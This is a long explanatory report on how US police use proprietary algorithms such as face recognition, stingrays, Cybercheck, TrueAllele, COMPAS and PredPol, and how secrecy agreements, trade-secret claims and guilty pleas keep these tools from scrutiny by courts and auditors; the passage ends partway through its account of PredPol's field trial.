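# Police use of proprietary algorithms: secrecy, parallel construction and auditing

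## Police algorithms and the checks they are meant to face

Police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen, identify faces, track cars, interpret DNA and, more recently, write police reports. Much of this software is proprietary, meaning that a private company owns it and controls who may see its code, data and test results. American law gives judges, defence lawyers, legislators and auditors ways to question police methods, and in principle these apply to algorithms as much as to informants or fingerprints. But they work only when somebody knows that an algorithm was used, and often nobody outside the police does.

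In a hypothetical case, a man robs a convenience store at knifepoint. The best still from the store's camera is blurry and shows him from a high angle with his hood up. A detective uploads it to a face-recognition service, which returns a list of people who look something like him. Ray Dunn, whose photograph is on file from an old arrest, is third on the list. The detective shows the clerk six photographs, including Dunn's, and the clerk picks him. The detective truthfully writes in her request for an arrest warrant that the victim identified Dunn from a photo line-up, and a judge signs it. Dunn cannot pay bail, and after five weeks in jail he accepts the prosecutor's offer of a lesser charge and release that day. His lawyer never learns that software picked out Dunn's face before the clerk did.

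Nobody in this story lied, and Dunn may be guilty. But the clerk's choice is not fully independent evidence. The software returned Dunn because he resembles the man in the still, so a witness who agrees about the resemblance adds less than the judge supposes.

### The tools in outline

Place-based crime prediction uses records of past crime to forecast where offences will cluster, so that commanders can send patrols there. Person-based prediction estimates who is likely to commit a crime or fall victim to one. Some American forces have moved away from predictions about people, citing limited value and harm to privacy, according to the Department of Justice's 2024 report to the president, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*. Person-based prediction has not disappeared, though. Cushing's *Probable cause stories* relays a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that Border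 Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

Face recognition compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a store of known faces and returns a list of similar faces, called the candidate list. Number-plate readers are cameras that read the plates of passing cars and check them against lists of wanted vehicles. The system keeps the readings, so an officer can also trace where a car has been. DNA-mixture software analyses samples containing DNA from several people and calculates how strongly a sample supports the claim that a suspect contributed to it.

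Gunshot detection uses microphones around a neighbourhood and software that classifies loud bangs as gunfire or something else and estimates where they came from. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has long criticised police surveillance, lists it with face recognition and plate readers among the tools that have led to wrongful arrests. Report-drafting software turns the sound from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. Axon, the dominant seller of body cameras, offers one such product, Draft One, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, thinks it could free up a quarter of an officer's time. *Police stories*, by Cushing, Masnick and Maass, describes how a report-writing program in Heber City, Utah, produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. An error like that does little harm because anyone can spot it, but a plausible invention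 would be much harder to catch.

Defence lawyers are more likely to get a chance to challenge some of these tools than others. Prosecutors usually want a jury to hear about a DNA result, so they must call an expert whom the defence can cross-examine. Police use a face match or a plate alert before the arrest, and the prosecution can often win without mentioning it.

### From a lead to an arrest

Dunn's name is at first an investigative lead, which is information that points police to a person but cannot properly justify an arrest by itself. At this stage only the police can question the tool, and their rules vary widely. The Department of Justice found that some agencies let investigators run face searches at their own discretion, others require reasonable suspicion or probable cause, and some jurisdictions ban police from using the technology. It recommended that a trained examiner, ideally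 from outside the case team, review the results, and suggested hiding the similarity scores from that examiner because people tend to defer to a system's output. It also pointed to a Detroit rule against holding a line-up based on a face match alone. The rule requires independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime first, so it would have prevented police from showing the clerk Dunn's photograph.

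To get a warrant, the detective needs probable cause, the same level of evidence US police need to make an arrest. The standard is not very high. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to make a practical, common-sense decision about whether the facts in the officer's sworn statement (the affidavit) show a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime.

*Gates* is a useful comparison for a software tip because it began with an anonymous letter. The letter accused an Illinois couple of dealing drugs and predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly down and bring the car back. Police and federal agents watched much of this happen, and the court gave that corroboration significant weight. A face match makes no predictions for police to check, so they can corroborate it only by finding some other link to the crime, such as the suspect's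 phone near the shop or the stolen money in his flat. Another person's opinion that he looks like the culprit hardly counts as corroboration.

The judge who reviews a warrant application is the first outsider with the power to refuse it, but the judge reads only what the officer chose to write, and nobody speaks for the suspect. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) was filed for a Fort Myers man whom police arrested and accused of trying to lure a child. It alleges that the warrant application omitted the low quality of the probe image and a plate-reader query indicating that his vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. If these allegations are true, police had output from one tool that undercut the output of another and did not tell the judge.

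Some officers go further and treat the match as probable cause. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, traced wrongful arrests in that city to this mistake. In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police arrested and jailed the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith let the suit go ahead and, for now, denied the detective qualified immunity, which often shields officials from paying damages. The ruling came about two years after the arrest, and because Osorio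 had learned of the match and could prove he was somewhere else.

In its 2024 survey, the Department of Justice cited seven publicly reported mistaken arrests associated with face recognition, almost all of them of Black people. By June 2026, the tally in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) was over a dozen. Both figures are minimums, because they cannot include someone in Dunn's position, who pleads guilty without ever hearing about the search.

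### From a charge to a plea

After the arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. In federal cases, according to the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, a judge reviews the arrest reports at the first hearing and looks again for probable cause, and a grand jury decides whether the prosecutor's evidence is enough to require a trial. Not all states require a grand jury, as the Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process* notes. Any of these people could ask how police first identified the suspect, but they work from material that police and prosecutors supply. If that material omits the software, they have to think of the question themselves.

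The defence's best chance comes during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must show the other certain evidence. In addition to the ordinary discovery rules, the Brady duty, named after *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), requires prosecutors to hand over evidence favourable to the accused, whether or not the defence asks for it. According to the Department of Justice's *Issues Related To Discovery, Trials, And Other Proceedings*, a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors, the Constitution requires disclosure only of evidence that would have a reasonable probability of winning an acquittal in the hands of a capable defence. Prosecutors must look for such evidence in the files of everyone on the prosecution team, including local police.

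A defence lawyer would say that a face search counts as favourable evidence, because two people ranked above Dunn on the candidate list and either might be the robber. A prosecutor could answer that the list proves nothing, that no jury would be allowed to see it, and that the Brady duty does not ordinarily cover inadmissible evidence. Federal policy leans towards the defence, since it also requires prosecutors to disclose information that bears significantly on whether their own evidence is admissible. But that policy gives defendants no enforceable rights, and it does not bind the state prosecutors who would handle a shop robbery.

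Practice has sometimes fallen well short of either reading. Just Security's *What If Police Use 'Rekognition' Without Telling Defendants?* cites a 2016 finding by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology that Pinellas County, Florida, had searched its face database thousands of times, yet prosecutors had never disclosed the technology in response to public defenders' Brady motions. This doesn't prove deliberate concealment, but it shows that a legal duty to disclose can exist for years without producing a single disclosure. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* offers one reason. By the time the defence sees the file, the case may rest on evidence that police found later, such as a car, property or a confession, while the step that first tied the defendant to the crime remains undisclosed.

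A defendant who learns that police used an algorithm can file a motion to suppress under the exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using evidence that police obtained through an illegal search and, usually, any further evidence it led them to. In the Ohio murder case against a man named Tolbert, the trial judge threw out evidence from a search of his home, and prosecutors appealed. The ACLU of Ohio, which supported the defence, says in *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns About Use Facial Recognition Technology* that Cleveland police had not told the judge who issued the warrant that they were relying on face recognition. A judge also ruled that an officer's search of the plate reader network run by the company Flock was unconstitutional, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional*. Courts do review police use of these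 tools when someone challenges it.

Most cases end without a trial at which the defense could challenge an algorithm. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* covers 66,662 federal cases from fiscal year 2025, of which 97.7% ended in a guilty plea and 2.3%, roughly 1,500 cases, in a trial. Even among robbery cases, 94.6% ended in a plea. These figures count only people who were sentenced, so they leave out acquittals and dropped cases and overstate the share of all charges that end in a plea. They also cover only the federal courts. Still, U.S. Courts puts the share of federal defendants who plead guilty at more than 90%.

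A guilty plea means there is no trial, so the defense loses the cross-examination and expert evidence that might have exposed a weak tool. In the sequence described in the FBI's *A Brief Description of the Federal Criminal Justice Process*, a defendant who has already reached a deal can plead guilty at arraignment, the hearing where defendants answer the charges, before discovery begins. The Department of Justice also reminds its prosecutors, citing *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), that the Constitution creates no general right to discovery for plea negotiations. Dunn had to weigh five weeks in jail against an offer of release without the one fact that might have changed his lawyer's advice. Because so few cases reach trial, a tool can be in use for years before any court rules on whether it works.

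### Checks outside the courtroom

Other institutions can examine a tool without waiting for a defendant to challenge it. Legislatures can ban it or limit how police use its results. Kentucky has a statute on police face recognition, and the Kentucky League of Cities' (2025) accompanying model policy provides that the process "does not by itself establish probable cause". Osorio's complaint describes a similar rule at the Florence police department, which did not prevent his arrest. Congress has been less active. *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, argues that the federal government's AI framework does not address the constitutional limits on the government's own use of AI to search.

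Journalists and researchers can use public-records laws to request contracts, policies and logs, and these requests have helped establish many of the basic facts. The Department of Justice found no comprehensive national data on police face recognition, so it relied on a 2016 study based on records requests to 106 state and local agencies. The study found that at least 53 used the technology, had used it or planned to. Records requests don't require an arrest or a defendant, but they do depend on an agency being willing to search its files and, often, on a company not objecting.

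Inspectors and public auditors have a stronger position because they can question an agency from the inside. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies with law-enforcement duties and found that 20 had used face recognition between 2015 and 2020. Britain and the European Union countries also have data-protection regulators, independent bodies that enforce privacy law, including against the police. The United States has no general equivalent. Federal agencies must instead publish inventories of their own AI uses, and FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* found a 31% rise in the Justice Department's entries in a year. An inventory can reveal that a tool exists, but Dunn's lawyer could not have learned from one that a detective had used such a tool on Dunn.

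Each of these checks depends on information that someone else holds. A company may keep its test results to itself, an officer may leave a search out of a report or a warrant application, and a prosecutor may never ask about it. Sometimes the omission is deliberate, and officers build a second account of how they found the evidence, a practice known as parallel construction or, less often, parallel reconstruction. A law requiring prosecutors to tell defendants about a face search doesn't make a company publish its error rates, and an audit of the software doesn't correct a misleading affidavit. The question is therefore where information about a tool is lost and which remedy addresses each loss.

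## Contracts and trade-secret claims that keep the software closed

Police often agree to keep a tool secret before they have used it on anyone. The agreement may be with a federal agency or with the company that sells the tool, and the company can later ask a judge to protect its code. Lawyers and journalists know most about the agreements that the FBI required for a tracking device.

### The FBI's stingray agreements

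A cell-site simulator, usually called a stingray after a model made by the Harris Corporation, imitates a phone tower. Phones in range connect to it, so police can locate a particular phone in a neighbourhood and, with some equipment, intercept its traffic. Before a local force could buy one, it had to sign a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI. The FBI attributed this requirement to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment. According to Techdirt's *New Documents Show FBI Instructing Law Enforcement To Throw Out Cases Rather* (2015), however, the FCC told a records requester that police had to coordinate with the FBI before buying a stingray but did not have to sign anything.

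Washington's Metropolitan Police accepted a six-page agreement that required it to contact the FBI if a court case might expose technical details, so that the FBI could ask it to seek dismissal, VICE News reported. The public saw the complete text of such an agreement only after the New York Civil Liberties Union won a lawsuit over the one in Erie County, New York, according to MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last*. The sheriff's office there promised that it "will, at the request of the FBI, seek dismissal of the case" rather than reveal information about the device, in a passage Gizmodo reprinted. A sheriff cannot dismiss a prosecution, so the clause could work only if the prosecutor cooperated.

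Some prosecutors have offered lenient deals rather than disclose evidence about stingrays. Privacy SOS, a site run by the ACLU of Massachusetts, recounts a Florida armed-robbery case in which the defence lawyer demanded that prosecutors present their stingray evidence. They instead offered the defendant, who faced years in prison, six months' probation. If he was guilty, the deal spared him most of his sentence to protect a secret that newspapers were already writing about. The Intercept's *FBI Chooses Secrecy Over Locking Up Criminals* (2016) cites reports from New York and Florida that the FBI told prosecutors to offer a deal or drop the case. It also describes a Baltimore judge who reluctantly threw out key murder evidence because police had used a stingray without a search warrant and hidden the device under their agreement with the FBI.

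The FBI disputes part of this account. In 2015 it said that the agreements did not stop police from acknowledging that they had used a stingray, and that it had never told a force to drop a case. Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following* (2015) called the second claim possibly true and completely unverifiable. The dismissal clause doesn't settle the matter, since the FBI may have held a power that it never used. It may not have needed to use it, because officers who believed the agreement required secrecy would keep quiet without being told to by the FBI. A Baltimore detective, asked whether he thought the agreement instructed him to withhold evidence even under a court order, answered yes, according to The Century Foundation's *What's Behind the FBI's Obsessive Stingray Secrecy*.

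Secrecy also changed how officers applied for warrants. Privacy SOS's *Do you really know where the evidence against you came from?* reprints testimony by Corbitt, an officer in Tallahassee, Florida, who had used a stingray more than 200 times in about three years. He thought the device could establish probable cause very effectively, but his unit preferred other legal methods, "simply for having to reveal that in a document". Privacy SOS concludes that the department never used stingray information to establish probable cause for a warrant. Corbitt said only that the department had never obtained a warrant based solely on the equipment, so some judges may have seen the device mentioned beside other evidence.

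The FBI wanted this secrecy to keep suspects from evading surveillance. In a lawsuit over the Tucson police's stingray records, an FBI agent quoted the agreement's rationale, which the ACLU published: disclosure would reveal sensitive capabilities and might help the subjects of investigations. The Century Foundation replied that none of the documents it had seen contained such details, and that everyone already knows the best countermeasure, which is to turn the phone off or leave it at home. This is a good argument against hiding the device's existence, but a weaker one against hiding its technical limits, such as which networks a given model cannot imitate, because a careful criminal could use those. But Corbitt was hiding the fact that police had used a stingray, which a defendant needs to know before he can challenge the search.

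The practice continued after the first wave of publicity. FBI documents obtained by the ACLU include a May 2020 email stating that the FBI would not deploy a device for local police until they had read and acknowledged its agreement. The documents also describe a "jigsaw" theory, under which the FBI withholds even minor details because somebody might assemble them into a full picture. The theory has some basis, since intelligence analysts do work that way, but it sets no limit on what the FBI can withhold, because any fact might be part of the picture.

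### Clearview's terms of use

Companies also write their own restrictions. Clearview AI sells police a face-search service that compares a probe image with billions of photographs copied from social media and public websites. For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), the Washington Post obtained the company's contracts with several police departments. In the contracts, Clearview warned that its program was not designed to be the only means of identifying someone, and stipulated that search results were "not intended nor permitted to be used as admissible evidence" in court or in any court filing.

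Read charitably, this is sound advice. The company is telling its customers in writing that a candidate list is an investigative lead, as the Department of Justice and the Kentucky model policy also do. But the words about court filings go further, because an officer's sworn warrant application becomes a court filing when he submits it. An officer who takes the clause literally cannot tell the judge how he got the suspect's name, and he will write something vaguer, as many officers do after face searches.

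A contract between a company and a city cannot release an officer from the duty not to mislead a judge, or a prosecutor from the Brady duty. The clause also did not stop police from relying on the software. In the Cleveland case against Tolbert, the search that the trial judge threw out was based on a Clearview result alone, according to Gizmodo's *Facial Recognition Backfires on Police in Ohio Murder Case*.

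The clause affects trials most. When prosecutors offer a software result to a jury, the defence can ask the judge to decide whether the software is reliable, and sometimes it wins. The Post describes a 2024 theft case in Minnesota in which a judge excluded a face-recognition result because the software did not "consistently produce accurate results". If a company forbids its customers to offer the result as evidence, no judge has to decide whether the software is reliable. In an Ohio assault case where Clearview's results were disclosed, the candidates included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, pointed out that the first two results showed the perpetrator, who later pleaded guilty. Neither the defence nor the prosecution can raise such details at trial if the list stays with the police.

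### Records laws and purchases that nobody votes on

One exemption in public-records laws protects investigative methods. MuckRock's *FBI Stingray disclosure notifications* records a request for letters in which local police had notified the FBI that somebody wanted information about stingrays. The FBI refused under exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act, saying that release would disclose investigative techniques. On another occasion it would neither confirm nor deny that it had any stingray agreements. Lee, a former ACLU paralegal, objects that whether the FBI still imposes conditions on local police is not a technique. That seems right, especially since courts and newspapers had already published the agreements.

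States have similar exemptions, which police sometimes apply too broadly. Ryan Gallagher, a deputy chief in Coral Springs, Florida, told the Post that investigative techniques are exempt from the state's disclosure laws, and his department instructs officers to leave face searches out of their written reports. But an exemption limits public access to records and doesn't govern what officers write in them. Gallagher added that the department would disclose the source of a lead if asked in a criminal proceeding, but the defendant would have to think to ask.

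The other exemption covers trade secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, by the American privacy-advocacy group EPIC, argues that such exemptions often keep people from learning which tools their own police use. A company can mark its proposal, manual and accuracy tests as confidential, and a records officer who releases a marked page may start a dispute with the company. A non-disclosure agreement gives police another reason to refuse. In the Tucson case, the FBI agent cited the police's agreement with the FBI as a reason to keep the records closed.

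American courts have not always deferred to companies in this way. Kapczynski (2022), a law professor at Yale, describes largely forgotten cases in which the Supreme Court, during the era when it was most protective of business, rejected trade-secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know. Records laws also still produce results. The Post asked more than 100 police departments about face recognition and got arrest records from only 30, but those records covered over 1,000 cases.

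A records request also requires someone to suspect that a tool exists, and people usually find out because a city pays for it. Many local governments require competitive bids or a council vote only above a certain price, and a free trial, grant or gift can fall below it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated its software to New Orleans starting in 2012, so the city never had to approve a purchase.

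Some sellers of forensic software also run cases for free. Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes the DNA-mixture program TrueAllele, screened more than 20 evidence items at no charge for police in a New York murder case, according to its *People of New York v Edward Holley, Sr*. Police then asked for a formal report on the two items that had produced a match. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, markets Cybercheck, a service that supposedly uses public internet data to work out where a suspect was. Its sales staff regularly offered to run police departments' cases for free, according to WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). For paying customers, WIRED found prices as low as $309 a case, an $11,000 contract for 20 cases in Yakima County, Washington, and a $30,000 trial contract with Ohio's state investigators.

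### Trade secrets in criminal trials

Even if the defence finds out about a tool whose output prosecutors intend to use, the company can claim trade-secret privilege, a rule of evidence that many states have written into law. The company first has to show that it holds a real secret and that disclosure would hurt it. The defendant then has to show a need for the information. If he does, the judge weighs that need against the harm to the company and may order disclosure under a protective order, which restricts who can see the material and how they can use it.

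Courts have also refused access without relying on the privilege, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in connection with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information and that he could not check the accuracy of a formula he could not see.

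The court rejected the argument. It reasoned that Loomis could verify the inputs, which were his questionnaire answers and his criminal record, and that Northpointe had published a guide describing the kinds of factors it used. The sentencing judge had also seen no more than Loomis had, because the judge did not know the weights either. That shared ignorance may make the procedure even-handed, but it does not make the score any more likely to be right.

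The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required each report to carry warnings, including one about the secret weights. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring, complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and noted that her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it. Written Description (2017), a blog on intellectual-property law, reports that the U.S. Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view of the case and then declined to hear it.

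Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) is the fullest argument against letting companies use the trade-secret privilege against defendants. An early version of the article called the privilege "harmful, ahistorical, and unnecessary".

1. Courts developed the privilege for civil lawsuits, in which the person demanding a secret may be a business rival who wants to exploit it. Its use against criminal defendants is recent. A landmark is *People v. Chubbs* (2015), in which a California appeal court let Cybergenetics withhold TrueAllele's source code from a man facing trial for a 1977 murder.
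2. A criminal defendant is rarely anyone's competitor. He also has much weaker powers of discovery than a party to a civil suit, so he has little scope for fishing through a company's files.
3. Judges can already use protective orders and sealed hearings to stop a secret from spreading. What the privilege adds is the power to keep the secret from the defendant as well.
4. That power costs defendants a great deal. To overcome the privilege, a defendant must explain why he needs information that he hasn't seen, and some who have good grounds will fail.
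5. The privilege gives companies more than ordinary trade-secret law does. That law punishes people who steal or leak a secret, and a defence expert who reads code under a court order does neither.

She concludes that judges should order disclosure under protective orders where the evidence is relevant, and should not recognise a separate trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, she argues more broadly that identical rules of evidence produce different results in civil and criminal cases because the procedures differ so much.

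Much of the argument depends on protective orders being enough to prevent leaks. If the software leaked anyway, a small company could lose its main asset to help one defendant, and companies might stop developing forensic tools. Natalie Ram, another law professor, argues that developers of criminal-justice technology don't need trade secrecy to innovate at an efficient rate, according to Written Description. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) states that there is no evidence that an AI system's performance depends on keeping it secret. Garrett and Rudin (2024) call it a myth that opaque models perform better, and favour models that people can read. Their point is mostly about accuracy, though, and doesn't address a company's complaint that a rival could quickly copy a readable model.

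New Jersey's appeal court took a position close to Wexler's in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett, who was awaiting trial for murder, to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code so their experts could test the program before a hearing on its reliability. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read the code under supervision, with tight limits on taking notes and heavy financial liability for leaks. Its founder, Mark Perlin, argued that validation studies had already tested the program and that nobody could usefully read some 170,000 lines of code. The trial judge refused the request, but the appeal court reversed the decision.

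The court ruled that Pickett was entitled to the source code and the records of its development and testing, under a suitable protective order. It reasoned that a judge could not find that the program correctly carried out the underlying science unless the defence could examine it, and noted that reading source code had exposed errors in other DNA software. It told trial judges to consider whether the defence had a rational basis for the request, how specific the request was, how the court could protect the company's property, and any other facts particular to the case.

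Much of the difference between the results comes from the stage at which the software was used. Pickett's prosecutors needed a judge's approval before the jury could hear the result, so the judge could make access to the software a condition. Loomis's score was used at sentencing, where the rules of evidence are much looser. Software that produces only an investigative lead normally isn't examined at either kind of hearing, although the New Jersey court later ordered disclosure about a face search in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). *Pickett* binds only New Jersey's trial courts, while Butler reports in a law-review article that TrueAllele has identified defendants in nearly 1,000 criminal cases.

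### What a protective order can protect

Companies fear that disclosing source code will help rivals, and courts have long experience handling that concern. In patent and trade-secret suits, direct competitors routinely have to show each other source code, typically on a computer with no internet connection, to outside experts whom the code's owner can veto. A criminal court can use the same arrangements for a defendant who has no software business. Some risk remains, because defence experts may also work for competing vendors and a popular program might go through dozens of reviews in different states. Judges can reduce much of this risk by excluding particular experts or letting one team's review serve several cases.

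The terms can also be so strict that the defence learns little even when the company complies with an order for access. An expert who can read 170,000 lines of code on a screen but cannot run them will miss faults that appear only when the program handles real data.

Police worries about evasion are harder to judge in general. A protective order can let the defendant's lawyer learn a stingray's technical limits while keeping them from the public, but police don't want the defendant to learn them either. Judges sometimes solve this by restricting material to lawyers and experts, or by examining it privately. These measures can't be used to hide the fact that police used a tool, because the lawyer has to know that to make any argument. Police also have less to lose by disclosing that fact, because a defendant in custody cannot evade a search that has already happened, and most people know that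 phones and faces are traceable.

### Cybercheck

Global Intelligence resisted disclosure even when a court offered protection. According to the company's founder, Adam Mosher, its Cybercheck software runs more than 700 algorithms over public data to assemble a "cyber profile" of a suspect's email addresses, phone numbers, online names and similar identifiers. The software then reports which wireless devices the profile contacted, where and when, with an accuracy figure that often exceeds 90%. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. Prosecutors in a New York case gave lower figures of nearly 8,000 cases and nearly 300 agencies, according to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database.

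There was good reason to doubt that the method could work at all. Rob Lee, a specialist in open-source intelligence at the SANS Institute, told WIRED that to learn whether a device had contacted a particular network, an analyst must either intercept the signal or get the device's or the network's logs. Neither is public. Yet juries saw Cybercheck reports in at least two Ohio murder trials, those of Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, whose lawyers did not challenge the reports. An Ohio appeal court upheld both convictions, in *State v. Mahdi* (2023) and *State v. Black* (2024). The Summit County prosecutor's office, which handled the cases, says that detectives had found the same information independently. If so, the convictions may have been sound without Cybercheck, and they don't show whether it works.

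Donald Malarcik, a defence lawyer in the same county, examined the Cybercheck evidence more closely. His client Phillip Mendoza was accused of a shooting on August 2, 2020, in which a toddler died. A police employee had apparently typed August 20 into the system by mistake. Cybercheck placed Mendoza at the scene on that wrong date, with a claimed accuracy of 93.13%, and later produced a second report that was identical except for the corrected date. The company stands by both reports, saying he could have been there on both days. Malarcik asked for a Daubert hearing, at which a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury, and prosecutors withdrew the evidence two days beforehand. Mendoza later pleaded guilty. As with the Florida robbery, the withdrawal is little evidence of whether the defendant committed the crime.

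Trial judges in Summit County began ordering disclosure of the company's software. In Javion Rankin's case, the judge ordered the state in June 2023 to hand over the software, algorithms and data behind the report. Prosecutors said they did not have the algorithms and could not get them, so the judge excluded the evidence. In the case of the brothers Demonte and Demetrius Carr, Mosher testified that he had offered defence experts in another case a meeting lasting days to see how the technology worked. He would not "blindly send" the material, "even under a protective order". The judge gave the state 48 hours to hand it over and then excluded the report.

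Prosecutors appealed and won both cases in September 2024, on grounds unrelated to whether Cybercheck worked. In *State v. Carr*, the Ohio Court of Appeals held that excluding the evidence was too severe a first step, because nobody had subpoenaed Mosher and the trial judge had not considered a postponement or a Daubert hearing. In *State v. Rankin*, the court reversed because the trial judge had tried to replicate the report himself with Google searches.

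Neither appeal was decided on trade-secret privilege. Ohio's rules require prosecutors to share material that they possess or that is reasonably available to them, and a company in Canada held the code. A company can therefore keep its software closed without a judge ever deciding that it has a valid secret. Abolishing the privilege, as Wexler wants, would not prevent this. The *Carr* judges raised a possible remedy. Since Cybercheck serves only law enforcement, they wrote, one could argue that it acts for the state and that its software is reasonably available to prosecutors, but they left the question undecided.

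Access to the code might not have helped much anyway. Cybercheck doesn't keep the data it searches, and Mosher testified in Texas that it couldn't, because the data would run to zettabytes (a zettabyte is more than a trillion gigabytes). An expert with the full program therefore could not rerun the search that produced a given report. Malarcik also alleges that experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code for searching public websites, where Mosher had described a million lines. The company did not answer WIRED's questions about this. If Malarcik is right, the secrecy hid the fact that the claimed method did not exist, and a judge weighing a trade-secret claim cannot rule out that possibility without seeing the code.

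Outside Ohio, prosecutors tended to withdraw the evidence or drop the charges before a judge could rule. In Midland County, Texas, they withdrew a report halfway through a Daubert hearing in January 2024, before the defence had cross-examined Mosher, because nobody could find the printer that the defendant's profile had supposedly contacted. A jury convicted the defendant without it. In Boulder County, Colorado, prosecutors dropped the charges after a defence investigator discovered that Mosher had not testified in two Canadian cases he had cited as experience. This can help a defendant as much as a favourable ruling, but it sets no precedent, so the next defendant's lawyer has to begin again.

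Police also had problems with Cybercheck. Ohio's state investigators submitted more than a dozen cases, got no results on many of them and decided against another contract. The software's best result on record came in South Elgin, Illinois, where a report placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, and police later learned that the pair had lived there. But the sergeant couldn't use the lead to get a search warrant because the company had supplied nothing to support it.

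Cybercheck's most recent known test in court was in New York. State police arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for the murder of Megan McDonald twenty years earlier, and cited Cybercheck in the criminal complaint. Gomez (2024) published messages in *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* showing that an investigator and Cybercheck's founder knew that local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. The court found the Cybercheck evidence unreliable and excluded it, Gomez (2026) reported in *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial*. According to Cybergenetics, the judge did admit results from TrueAllele, the program at issue in *Pickett*, without holding a hearing. The first jury could not agree, and a second acquitted Holley on March 18, 2026, after he had spent more than two years in jail.

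## Crime-prediction software and what outsiders learned about it

The scientists who created PredPol, one of the earliest and reportedly most widely used crime-prediction programs, published their formula in a statistics journal, so its method was much less secret than Cybercheck's. But for about ten years, almost nobody outside the company and its customers could see its forecasts or find out what officers did with them. Outsiders got their first proper look because the company left its files on an open server, and they could test the forecasts only because a New Jersey police department released records that other departments had withheld.

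### From crime reports to patrol boxes

PredPol predicts where crimes are likely to occur, using a method borrowed from the study of earthquakes. A burglary temporarily raises the chance of another burglary nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Statisticians call this kind of model a self-exciting point process.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, explain how the software worked when police in Los Angeles tested it:

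1. Whenever police entered a new report of a burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle, their records system sent its date, time, type and address to the software.
2. The software divided each police division into squares 150 metres wide, roughly the size of a city block, and assigned each crime to a square.
3. Once a day it used the past 365 days of reports to calculate a crime rate for every square.
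4. It ranked the squares by that rate and marked the top 20 on a map for the coming shift. Officers received the map at roll call, with instructions to "get in the box" whenever they had time to spare.

The formula for the rate in a single square is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime at time t, for instance in crimes per day. The background rate, μ, reflects lasting features of the place, such as a car park that attracts thieves. Each tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same square, and Σ means adding one term for each such crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. If time is measured in days, a follow-on crime comes on average 1/ω days after the crime that set it off. The exponential function, exp, shrinks each term towards zero as time passes.

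Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 0.02 (one crime every 50 days), θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027, which raises the square's rate from 0.02 to about 0.047. Thirty days after the burglary, it adds about 0.0015.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω even though nobody can observe which burglaries were aftershocks. It starts with guesses, calculates the probability that each crime followed from an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats this until the estimates stabilize.

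The formula has no term for race, income or any particular person. It also has no term for crimes that nobody reported or noticed, so it forecasts what the police will record next.

### The developers' field trial

The best evidence for PredPol comes from tests in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, a crime analyst and the algorithm each produced a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked the same except for where the boxes were, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

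Patrols may prevent the crimes that a map predicts, which would make an accurate map appear to fail. Mohler and colleagues therefore also counted the crimes inside boxes that officers had not received, in one Los Angeles division and two areas of Kent, England.

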